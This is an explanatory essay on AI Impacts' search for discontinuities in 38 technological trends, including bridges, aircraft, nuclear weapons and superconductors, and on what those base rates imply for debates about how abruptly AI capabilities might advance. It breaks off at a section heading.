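AI Impacts gives the Chakzam Bridge, a Tibetan bridge from 1430, a jump of 2,230 years and the George Washington Bridge a jump of 132 years, even though both are measured by span and each raised the previous record by a factor of about 1.9. The difference comes almost entirely from how slowly spans had grown before 1430.

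Fast trends have the opposite problem, because an advance must be enormous to count as a substantial jump. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person. The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* cites a simple extrapolation in which this length doubles every five to seven months. On the bridge trend before 1931, ten years of progress is 38 m, or about 7% of the record. On a metric that doubles every seven months, the slow end of that range, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. If an AI system could do one-hour tasks, its successor would have to do tasks that take a person about seventy years of full-time work to count as a substantial jump.

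If a new system raised the limit on task length overnight from one hour to a hundred hours, the gain would be less than seven doublings, or about four years of progress, which is well short of a substantial jump. A 1.9-fold gain, which equaled 132 years of progress in the case of the George Washington Bridge, would equal about six months here.

A low count of ten-year jumps means different things on slow and fast trends. If the bridge trend has no ten-year jumps, the record stayed within a few dozen metres of its expected path, but the same result on the AI trend rules out almost nothing that people would call abrupt. A search could find jumps in bridges but none in AI, even if AI's steps were far bigger, because ten years of progress is such a large change in a fast-moving metric. The threshold is even harder to reach when a trend is young. If an exponential trend is only six years old,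 a ten-year jump has to multiply the metric by more than all its growth so far.

Calendar years are still the right unit for a question about dates. If AI is already improving fast enough to advance a hundredfold in four years, a sudden hundredfold jump brings later milestones forward by only about four years. Measuring the jump in years helps show how much sooner than expected human-level AI might arrive, but it is much less useful for judging how much could change before a government or company has time to respond.

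Changing the unit doesn't fully solve the problem. The staff also tabulated other measures of each jump, including the factor by which it raised the previous record. That factor was about 1.9 for the George Washington Bridge and about 6 for the *Great Eastern*. But an AI metric that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 in an ordinary year, so by this measure a year of steady progress would look more abrupt than the bridge. It might be fairer to compare each advance with the usual step size in its own trend. Grace listed the distribution of step sizes as a question for further study, and thought it might help show which trends are likely to produce rare large steps.

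## What the search found in 38 trends

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 38 trends. Of these, 14 were both large (at least a century) and robust, and they came from only ten events. Bridges, aircraft and explosives are useful to examine first because their records differed so much.

### Bridges, aircraft and explosives

The table lists the eight jumps in the longest bridge span and marks the five that counted as jumps on every straight line AI Impacts tried.

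| Bridge | Year | Main span | Jump | A jump on every line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakzam | 1430 | 137 m | 2,230 years | Yes |
| Menai | 1826 | 176 m | 146 years | No |
| Great Suspension Bridge | 1834 | 271 m | 403 years | Yes |
| Wheeling | 1849 | 308 m | 70 years | No |
| Niagara Clifton | 1869 | 384 m | 14 years | Yes |
| George Washington | 1931 | 1,067 m | 132 years | Yes |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 1,280 m | 19 years | No |
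| Akashi Kaikyo | 1998 | 1,991 m | 56 years | Yes |

Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. The Great Suspension Bridge added about 95 m to the record the Menai Bridge had set eight years earlier. That counts as 403 years of progress because spans had grown so slowly for most of history. The record rose by about 8 cm a year on average before 1826 and by nearly 11 m a year afterwards, though the staff found no clear turning point. At the later rate, 95 m is about nine years of progress, so the bridge opened about a year ahead of the newer trend.

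Of the eight, Grace counted only the George Washington Bridge as robust, and she wasn't sure why it was so long. One possible reason is demand, since it connects New York City with New Jersey and by 2016 carried more motor vehicles than any other bridge in the world. The design was also new. The chief engineer, O. H. Ammann, relied on an unconfirmed theory that a longer deck needs less stiffness for its length because its own weight steadies it. His deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, while the usual ratio for long suspension bridges was about 60. ASCE credits Ammann's more flexible design with saving nearly $10 million.

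AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) found only one substantial jump in airspeed between 1903 and 1976, which came from the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, the test pilot Peter Twiss flew it at 1,132 mph on 10 March 1956, beating the previous year's record by more than 300 mph. The record had been rising by an average of 16 mph a year, so the gain equaled about 19 years of progress at that rate.

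From then until 1965, the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year. At that rate, a gain of 300 mph takes less than two and a half years, so the Fairey Delta 2 was far ahead of the old trend but close to the new one. The metric covers only official records set by crewed aircraft that take off under their own power, which excludes rocket planes launched from bombers.

Nuclear weapons are a much more extreme case. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the best rating rose from about 0.5 for early gunpowder, around the year 800, to about 2 by 1942. Fat Man, one of the first nuclear bombs, had a rating of about 4,500 in 1945.

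Going from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings in a little over 1,100 years, or one doubling every 570 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 is another eleven doublings, which would have taken more than 6,000 years at the same rate. AI Impacts' calculation gives around 7,000. The staff also tried a straight line and an exponential without the early gunpowder, and the jump was still more than 3,000 years. If anything, the comparison understates the bomb's advantage, because its weight includes the casing and machinery while the weights for older explosives don't.

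AI Impacts thought this jump happened because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. It saw this as a more direct cause than the one people sometimes give, that a chain reaction sustains itself only above a critical mass of material. Grace added that physicists had only recently discovered fission, and that the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs. By the time anyone understood that such a weapon was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort.

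Early nuclear bombs were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600 for the same explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce. Dividing the cost of the whole Manhattan Project among the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests raises the figure to about $111,000 per ton.

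This evidence is weak. The production cost comes from an anecdote in which a pilot told an admiral that the bomb on his plane had cost about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of a conventional bomb, so they may be far too low. AI Impacts also had no long record of explosive prices to calculate a jump from. A 2013 US plan to build 3,000 weapons works out at roughly $400 per ton, although some of those may have been refurbishments. If that figure is about right, nuclear explosives eventually became much cheaper than TNT had been, but the change may have taken decades.

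### The ten events

The table lists the ten events behind the large robust jumps, with the number of trends in which each one produced such a jump.

| Event | Date | Metric | Jump | Trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 years | 3 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship tonnage and displacement | about 400 years | 2 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years | 1 |
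| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years | 1 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 years | 1 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 years | 2 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 years | 1 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 years | 1 |
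| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 years | 1 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 years | 1 |

The figure of 351 years for the 1919 flight comes from the case study on passenger travel. Korzekwa's figure of about 500 years was evidently a rougher estimate.

A jump of hundreds of years can have narrow effects. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, and Grace calculated that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* used a 140-character message as its measure and called this choice somewhat arbitrary. The cable also failed after about six weeks, and eight years passed before another one worked.

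The Paris Gun may not have required any new ability. German forces used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 42 km. It was inaccurate, wore out its barrels quickly and carried a small payload, so its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggested that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to, in which case the altitude record jumped because of new demand for such a weapon.

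The superconductor, by contrast, was a scientific surprise. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. For mercury, the first one known, that temperature is 4.2 kelvin (K), and for decades the record high rose by an average of 0.41 K a year. Physicists understood the leading theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around 30 K, and the following year a related one, YBa2Cu3O7, worked at over 90 K. At the old rate, that rise of about 60 K would have taken nearly 150 years.

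### How a threshold causes a jump

Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic. Grace noticed that aircraft and missiles had followed the same pattern. An aircraft can't set a record for crossing an ocean until it can fly that far. Aircraft might get faster every year without affecting the record, until their range is long enough and all those gains count at once.

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as a substantial jump. But the first aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and the shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight in June 1919, in a modified bomber, they averaged about four times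 the speed of the fastest liner. Most of that lead had built up gradually over the previous sixteen years.

With a ballistic missile, range and speed can't be separated. The missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to be moving fast when its engines stop if it is to land far away. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, has

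range = v² / g

where v is its speed at launch and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². To travel 1,600 miles, v has to be about 5,000 m/s. The missile's speed over the ground is v divided by the square root of 2, or about 7,000 knots. The fastest transatlantic aircraft in 1945 averaged 288 knots, so the first missile to cross was bound to beat the aircraft record by a huge margin unless aircraft became far faster first.

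AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the first missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots to avoid a jump of a century, and that at that speed it would have landed within 300 km of its launch site. The Soviet R-7, which made its first successful test flight in August 1957, probably averaged about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts wasn't sure of its true speed, but no plausible speed was low enough to avoid the jump.

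Grace pointed out that an observer who watched rockets could plausibly have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the speed needed to cross an ocean follows from the formula. An observer who watched only the Atlantic record would have had no warning.

This explanation depends on the threshold, because without one, a fast-improving technology that overtakes a slower one bends the overall record but causes no jump. If rockets start below the altitude record and reach a little higher each year, the record begins to rise faster once they pass it. A threshold prevents the new technology from competing until it is far ahead. The telegraph may be another example, because telegraphs worked on land before anyone laid a cable across the Atlantic. Grace left open how common the pattern is.

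### Famous inventions without a clear jump

Several inventions with a reputation for changing the world, including penicillin, caused no robust jump on the metrics AI Impacts chose. For penicillin, these were US syphilis deaths, US syphilis cases and the effectiveness of syphilis treatment. Deaths fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. An earlier drug was about as effective, though much more unpleasant to take. Penicillin's great advantage may have been that patients were more willing to complete the treatment, which no available data series measures well.

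Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was a jump of 10 to 25 years in the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. AI Impacts also found two lesser-known gins, from 1747 and 1788, that appear to be jumps of more than a thousand years each. But records from that time are so sparse that it may have missed devices that came between them. Grace counted none of the three jumps as robust.

After the invention of printing, the number of books produced doubled every 43 years, up from every 104 years before. The real price of books also fell sharply, but it had apparently fallen about as much shortly before, when paper replaced parchment. Particle accelerators and telecommunications improved smoothly on every measure the staff used. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps either.

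These results are weaker evidence against jumps than they seem, because the staff may have missed jumps on other metrics. When breech-loading rifles appeared, for example, other guns already fired as quickly, but the rifles might still have been a jump on a measure that combined firing rate with other qualities.

### How often jumps happened

The same 14 large robust jumps make such jumps sound common or rare, depending on the denominator.

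| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with a substantial jump | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Trends with a large jump | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Trends with a large robust jump | 12 of 38 (32%) |
| Large robust jumps as a share of all substantial jumps | 14 of 88 (16%) |
| Share of new data points that were large robust jumps, average per trend | 1.4% |
| Large robust jumps per year, average per trend | about 0.1% |
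| Share of total progress from large robust jumps, average per trend | 14% |

The 32% figure covers whole histories, some thousands of years long, and counts closely related metrics as separate trends. Three of the 12 trends are versions of the height of the tallest structure, which were identical until long after the Pyramid of Djoser, and two are measures of ship size. Grouping the trends by case study gives 9 out of 21, or 43%.

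At 0.1% a year, a trend has about a 1% chance of a large robust jump in a given decade and about a 10% chance in a century. AI Impacts got this rate by dividing the number of jumps in each trend by the number of years it covered, then averaging the results. Pooling the years of every metric instead gives about 0.02% a year, but that figure mostly reflects thousands of early years with very little data.

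Large robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new records, but they accounted for 14% of progress on average, and for 38% in the trends that had at least one. Grace read the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arrived in such a jump, which makes it the most relevant of these figures for estimating the chance of a jump near the human level.

### Selection, short records and errors

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump, so the 32% is roughly an upper bound for technology in general. The staff could not tell how far it was above the true rate because they had not studied a random sample of trends.

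Short or patchy records have the opposite effect, because they can leave jumps out. For messages, the staff examined only 1492 to 1493 and 1841 to 1928, since they lacked adequate data for the years between. For explosives, they checked whether Fat Man was a jump and did not look for earlier ones. In seven trends they could do little more than check a single advance, and they found no jumps. Leaving out those seven raises the share of trends with a substantial jump from 53% to about 65%.

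Some of the jumps that Grace did not count as robust are probably noise. Columbus crossed the Atlantic much faster on his second voyage than on his first, which AI Impacts measures as a jump of 1,465 years. Its staff doubted that technology had much to do with it. The second time, Columbus knew where he was going and had a more experienced crew. Because passengers, messages and weapons all travelled by ship, this one voyage accounts for three of the 39 large jumps.

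AI Impacts expected its data to contain many minor errors, because it had already corrected so many. For example, Grace gives the altitude record before the Paris Gun as about one mile, but the project's own list includes a balloon that reached 7,280 m, or about four and a half miles, in 1803. A January 2023 note on AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) says it contains uncorrected errors, but that they probably don't affect the finding of no jumps.

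Grace wouldn't have been surprised if such corrections changed one or two events on the list of ten, but she would have been surprised if they added or removed more than three. This seems reasonable for the biggest jumps, since an error of a few decades makes little difference to a jump worth thousands of years of progress. The George Washington Bridge and the superconductor could more easily drop off the list, because neither is far above the hundred-year threshold.

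### Commoner than Grace had expected

AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low" in its 2018 review of arguments about AI. Two years later, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

She gave two reasons. First, good examples had been hard to find early on, and many suggestions turned out not to be jumps, which she had taken as evidence that jumps were rare. Better suggestions came in later, and the staff also found jumps where they hadn't been looking, so she concluded that their search had been ineffective. Second, the more systematic method turned up many jumps that nobody would notice by looking at a graph, though she was less sure how much those mattered.

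The new results don't prove the 2018 phrase wrong, because a rate of 0.1% a year is low and 32% is an upper bound. But the review relied on the low base rate in its replies to arguments for a jump in AI, and the larger search weakens those replies.

### Sempere's survey of fifty technologies

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere warned that he had noticed the *Great Eastern* because it was surprising, so it was weak evidence about base rates. He suggested going through a general list of fields instead.

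*A prior for technological discontinuities* examined 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Drawing mostly on Wikipedia, it classified 19 as having seen a jump, 13 as possibly having seen one and 18 as probably not. It called the jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) "big", including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors.

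To compare this with AI Impacts' results, Sempere guessed that a closer investigation would find a third of the 12 to be large and robust. This gives 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. He also thought AI Impacts' test for robustness was too strict, since it excluded the fall in book prices after the arrival of printing.

He then estimated how long a technology takes to have a big jump, using only technologies that had one. He left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. The average wait was 88 years, so he put the chance of a jump at about 1% a year for a technology that has one at some point. If only a tenth of technologies ever have one, the chance for a randomly chosen technology is about 0.1% a year. This matches AI Impacts' figure, though the agreement depends partly on his assumption about how many jumps are robust.

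A commenter from AI Impacts compared its search with Sempere's. AI Impacts started with technologies that somebody suspected of jumping, kept the promising ones and then measured them. Its 32% is therefore the share of promising cases that passed the final test, while Sempere estimated how many technologies look promising. Of the eight subjects that both projects covered, Sempere rated seven as plausible big jumps and one as a medium "maybe". AI Impacts found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust.

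If three in seven of Sempere's 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test, about 10% of his 50 technologies would have a large robust jump. That supports his estimate, but the three-in-seven rate comes from only seven cases. The commenter also thought the true rate for single technologies was substantially lower, because some entries, such as robotics, are whole fields containing many technologies. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries, and found big jumps in 24% of each group.

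Sempere's sample is much closer to random than AI Impacts', but he relied on quick personal judgements and suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many of them. He suggested a 30% chance of a large robust jump for AI, but said he had not reached that number in a principled way.

### Which metrics jump

Most of the substantial jumps were in one kind of metric. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as "product features", meaning qualities that are good for a product to have but aren't the main purpose of making it, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These 16 trends had 73 of the 88 substantial jumps, an average of 4.6 each, compared with 0.7 each for the other 22 trends. Six trends came closer to measuring a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. They had two substantial jumps between them and no large ones.

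Effort may explain part of this difference. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and that there are usually plenty of small ones to find. A metric that gets less attention might stay flat until something changes it suddenly. Explosives fit this idea, because power per weight jumped while cost, which matters more, didn't clearly improve. Atlantic travel offers some support too. Speed records rose in small steps from 1841 to 1909, when liners competed for an unofficial title. AI Impacts found more jumps later, when the record mattered less to aircraft operators.

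The pattern could also come from the way the staff chose trends. Features are easy to measure, and people are more likely to notice a jump in the height of a tower than in the value of an industry. Only three of the trends were attempts to measure overall value, including costs, and the staff found no jump in any of them. But the data for those three was so poor that the staff could easily have missed one.

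Most jumps happened after 1800, perhaps only because records are better for that period. Grace saw no obvious increase in their frequency since then. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused a robust jump of more than ten years, seven had happened by 1960.

### Jumps and changes in the growth rate

Grace also found that jumps often came with a lasting change in how fast a metric improved. By her count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with a substantial jump also had a sharp change in growth, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without one. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking.

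The Fairey Delta 2 and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 are two examples. After YBa2Cu3O7, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by an average of 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times as fast as before. The record for the most intense artificial light had been growing by about half a percent a year, but after a jump in 1943 it grew by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years. Grace did not consider that jump robust, but the change in growth was large.

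Part of this link comes from the method, which can count a lasting change in growth as one or two jumps if the records are far enough apart. After the first jet-propelled cars, growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year, but the new records came too close together for any of them to count as a jump.

Still, the link could help forecasters. Grace concluded that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump. If that is right, the main effect of a jump may come in the years after it. A company that assumed the Fairey Delta 2 was a one-off would have expected the airspeed record to rise by about 150 mph over the next nine years, but it rose by several times as much.

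The faster growth doesn't always last. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 m to 13 m when the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 m. Within about a century, four more record-breaking pyramids raised the height to 146.5 m. Then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

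## Whether the historical rate of jumps applies to AI

AI Impacts' 2018 case against expecting a jump near AGI rests on three premises: large jumps are rare, AI belongs to the class of technologies in which they are rare, and no fact about AGI in particular justifies a much higher estimate. AI Impacts supported the first premise with its early case studies and the third by answering eleven arguments for treating AGI as special. It gave no separate argument for putting AI in the same class as bridges and explosives. It began by asking how likely a jump would seem to someone with "no particular knowledge" of AGI, which puts AI in that class by default.

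The conclusion also covers only one kind of abrupt change. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) distinguished the "sudden emergence" of AGI from an "explosive aftermath". The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a jump to AGI, in which AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until an extremely capable one appears. In an explosive aftermath, capabilities change suddenly once AGI exists. AI could reach the human level gradually over decades and then improve explosively, or reach it in one step and then improve slowly. Garfinkel argued that people often treat one kind of change as implying the other. He added that a gradual emergence might leave ample time to deal with the risks, though that depends on how fast it is.

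A base rate of jumps is evidence about emergence. It says much less about the aftermath, which depends on feedback.

### How rare jumps would have to be

AI Impacts' larger search weakened the claim that jumps are rare. By 2020 its figures implied about a 1% chance of a large robust jump per decade, or 14% if the measure is the share of progress that came in such jumps. Evidence that triples the odds of a jump would raise a 1% chance to 3% and a 14% chance to about 33%. A moderately good argument that AGI is special is therefore enough to make a jump a serious possibility if we start from the higher figure.

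In 2021 Nuño Sempere objected that people debating takeoff kept using a base rate of 5%, when he had found big jumps in 24% of his fifty technologies. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had used the 5%, replied that 24% was reasonable for a jump at some point in a field's history. He gave a much lower probability to a jump around the human level, partly because that is a narrow stretch of the curve. He also argued that people had worked on AI for sixty years and were putting a lot of effort into it, so the easy gains were probably gone, and that nobody could name anything that seemed likely to cause a jump. He thought people could have foreseen the jump from nuclear weapons from the physics, but he allowed that this might be hindsight.

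Shah's reasons are sensible, but they are about AI and don't come from the historical count of jumps. Someone who expects AI to need an idea nobody has had yet won't be persuaded by the fact that nobody can name it.

### One algorithm

Some people expect a jump because intelligence might rest on a single simple algorithm. AI Impacts lists three reasons to think it might: evolution produced intelligence relatively quickly, the kinds of thinking needed to play Go may be nearly all that many other intellectual tasks require, and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) may already be the algorithm.

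These grounds lead to different forecasts. If nobody has found the algorithm yet, its discovery could bring a jump. But if deep learning is the algorithm, developers mostly need more hardware to run it, and hardware tends to improve steadily.

The staff judged the argument weak because simple inventions are common and jumps are rare. They said they would find it compelling if it turned out both that intelligence is unusually simple, even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The search compared kinds of metric, but comparing simple inventions with complicated ones would be a more direct test. Such a test might be worth doing, since one new superconducting compound was enough to break a trend of many decades in 1987.

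### Starting high

AI Impacts did not count jumps from zero, but some inventions start high on measures more interesting than the number of units. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and inventors did not have to start with albatross-sized flying machines and work up to that size. AGI might likewise start high on a measure that matters, especially since it would be the first member of a very unfamiliar class.

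The staff replied that if a trait matters, people have usually been pursuing the same benefit by other means, so a broader metric already exists and would jump as well. If AGI had some new trait that transformed the economy, for example, the ability to turn resources into profit would suddenly improve, and people have measured that for a long time. A technology can start high on a metric that nobody is trying to maximise, such as the width of an aeroplane. AI Impacts concluded that no technology is likely to start high on an interesting metric, and said a counterexample would change its mind.

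This reply shifts the question to broad metrics, where AI Impacts has its weakest evidence. Its staff acknowledged in 2018 that they might not have properly examined the effects of unusual new technologies on very broad metrics.

### The gun that has to reach 500 m/s

A technology's usefulness might jump even if the technology itself improves smoothly. For example, boats can get a little better every year until one year they can reach the next island. Perhaps AI will cross a similar threshold and suddenly become far more valuable.

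AI Impacts answered with a hypothetical example. Suppose the best guns fire bullets at 100 m/s, and a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 m/s than at just under, while extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. Value need not jump when someone builds the faster gun, although it seems that it must.

In an invented example, an ordinary gun costs $90 and gives its owner $100 worth of use, so each dollar buys about $1.11 of use. A 500 m/s gun would be worth $10,000, so manufacturers work hard to develop one and start selling it as soon as they can make it for less than that. If the first one costs $9,000, each dollar still buys about $1.11 of use, and the customer is hardly better off. But the speed record has jumped from 100 to 500 m/s, which is about 200 years of progress if it had been rising by 2 m/s a year. Value per dollar then climbs gradually as manufacturers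 bring the cost down, and doubles when the gun costs $4,500.

A technical measure can jump while value changes smoothly, because people put more effort into whatever they expect to bring a large reward, and that effort offsets most of the early gain. This would help explain why the jumps AI Impacts found were concentrated in product features.

The result depends on manufacturers knowing that the threshold exists, and on an expensive way to cross it appearing before a cheap one. If someone discovers by chance how to make the fast gun for $200, and no costlier method worked before, each dollar suddenly buys $50 of use, so value per dollar jumps along with speed.

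AI Impacts described this as a theoretical argument and did not know how well the evidence supported it. It still judged the case from payoff thresholds weak, partly because the case doesn't explain why AGI should be more prone to them than other technologies. A variant of the argument is that AGI would be more prone to them because it would compete with humans, and few technologies overtake anything so important. AI Impacts replied that people differ widely in ability and that machines overtake them at different times on different tasks, so there is no single threshold. It would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow on some important dimension.

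### Value and power

Whether there was a jump can depend on the choice of metric. AI Impacts expects the miles travelled per dollar on one brand of scooter to be jumpier than the figure for all scooters, which should be jumpier than the figure for all transport. Shah made a similar complaint about one of Sempere's big jumps, the take-off of the petroleum industry around 1850. Petroleum use may well have risen abruptly, as happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, but Shah wanted to know whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances had jumped too.

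Broad measures of value are the natural choice for forecasting the economic effects of AI, and the example of the gun is a reason to expect them to change fairly smoothly. But many people who worry about a jump are worried about power, meaning one group's ability to overpower the others. When the staff set out the argument from thresholds, they gave both economic value and the ability to take over the world as examples, but their reply deals only with value.

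The historical rate of jumps doesn't carry over easily to AI. An army that pays $9,000 for each fast gun has gained little per dollar, but it may still defeat an army whose guns reach only 100 m/s. High prices protect the customer's rivals only if the customer can't afford many guns. One side's lead at a given moment is what matters in a conflict, and a metric that records the best gun or the best price in each year doesn't measure that lead. The weapons trends in AI Impacts' search record features such as speed and explosive power, so they don't directly show how often a new weapon let one side overwhelm another.

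### Nuclear weapons as the test

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy concerns a single pile of uranium that goes quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive. The jump in the power of weapons is easy to confuse with this, but it is a separate event, and it is the one that matters for a base rate. By Grace's figures, the power of the best explosive doubled another ten times in the fifteen years after the first bombs, reaching 5 million times that of TNT by 1960.

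People who expect AI to progress smoothly point to the explosive yield per dollar of nuclear weapons. The first bombs did not clearly yield more per dollar than TNT, so on this measure they were like the $9,000 gun. AI Impacts cited nuclear weapons in support of that argument.

*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares nuclear weapons with firebombing by cost per death. It cites an estimate that firebombing cost about £5,000, perhaps $10,000, for each person killed, and assumes about 100,000 deaths per nuclear weapon. Killing 100,000 people by firebombing would therefore have cost around a billion dollars. Even with the cost of the Manhattan Project included, the wartime nuclear weapons were roughly competitive with firebombing. By 1950, with more than a hundred in the stockpile, they were about ten times cheaper. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that nuclear weapons brought no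 large jump in cost-effectiveness at first and then improved very fast.

Views from the time don't help much in checking them. According to a Brookings Institution study cited by AI Impacts, by 1950 people considered nuclear weapons especially cost-effective and adopted them for that reason, but nobody ever validated the belief. AI Impacts took the disagreement as a weak sign that nuclear weapons were neither radically better nor radically worse value than other weapons.

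Critics of this approach reply that yield per dollar doesn't measure what was new about nuclear weapons, which is that fission releases more than a million times as much energy per kilogram as a chemical explosive. A physicist could have estimated roughly how powerful a nuclear weapon might be by comparing the masses of uranium and its fission products, but not by studying only the history of explosives. On this view, the strategic situation after 1945 followed from what physics allowed, and trend lines were irrelevant.

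It was partly luck that the first atomic bombs cost about as much as TNT for the same yield, and the critics are right that the cost could easily have been different. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and producing fissile material. If bomb-grade uranium had been easy to obtain, the bombs would have been far cheaper than TNT, and yield per dollar would have jumped too. The gun argument is that effort offsets the gain when people can see a reward and work towards it for years, but physicists had only recently discovered fission.

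Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts thought nuclear weapons should stay in the class, and said their history should make people more worried about AGI. But he also offered an explanation for why they were unusual. The first version of a new technology is normally close to useless. This was true of the first laser, even though lasers had at least as large a physical advantage over other lights as nuclear weapons had over TNT. Laser builders could make a poor one and then improve it. The Manhattan Project had very little fissile material and was under wartime pressure, so its engineers solved the practical problems before they tested anything. AI developers can train and release many weaker systems on the way to a strong one, which makes AI more like the laser in this respect.

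### Christiano's case for smooth progress

Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts with Grace, published an argument for gradual takeoff on the same day in February 2018 that she posted hers. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) relies more on a claim about how inventions work than on counting past cases. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would bring almost as much growth and military power as the full version, so the world would already be transformed when the full version arrived.

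Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the economy, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. He expected rivals to have strong systems of their own for the same reason.

He called this a slow takeoff, but "slow" is misleading. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3 or 4% in recent decades. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that criticises part of his reasoning, observes that even his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view.

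The first of Christiano's two steps is more secure than the second. Almost everything has a slightly worse predecessor if one looks hard enough, but the predecessor doesn't always have nearly as much effect, as with nuclear weapons, which he called the biggest exception to the pattern. He said he would be pretty persuaded of a jump in AI if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in explosives.

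### Chimpanzees and humans

The argument he took most seriously is based on evolution. Humans are vastly more successful than other apes in certain ways, yet the evolutionary distance between them is small. If a minor change to an ape's brain produced science and cities, a minor change to an AI system might have a similarly large effect.

AI Impacts and Christiano gave much the same reply. Evolution selected for short-term survival and prosperity, not scientific ability, and it is unclear that humans were disproportionately better at surviving and prospering than earlier hominids. A trait that nobody is optimising, such as the height of buildings, can change abruptly. AI developers, however, are trying to make their systems useful. If evolution had selected for human-style success, it could probably have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat worse.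 The AI Impacts staff also suspected that much of the human advantage comes from groups sharing discoveries through language rather than from individual brains.

AI Impacts applied similar reasoning to brain size. If a larger brain brings outsized gains, an AI might improve dramatically when its developers give it more hardware. But developers who knew this would already be using enormous amounts of hardware, unless the opportunity had only just appeared. AI Impacts judged both arguments weak but listed findings that could make them compelling, including evidence that individual humans are vastly better than apes at some ability that evolution was, perhaps indirectly, selecting for.

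Yudkowsky thought this reply missed the point. He argued that evolution adds a modest number of genes at a time, yet whatever it added to an ape brain for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals also worked for nuclear physics. Small changes to a mind can therefore bring very broad gains, whatever evolution was selecting for. He accused Christiano of finding reasons to set the example aside and then going back to assuming smooth progress as though that assumption needed no defence.

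The human case is good evidence that such a change is possible, but it doesn't show that AI developers will reach generality in one step, since they are constantly looking for it and will sell partial versions. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines Christiano's reply in detail and reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### The exchange of 2021

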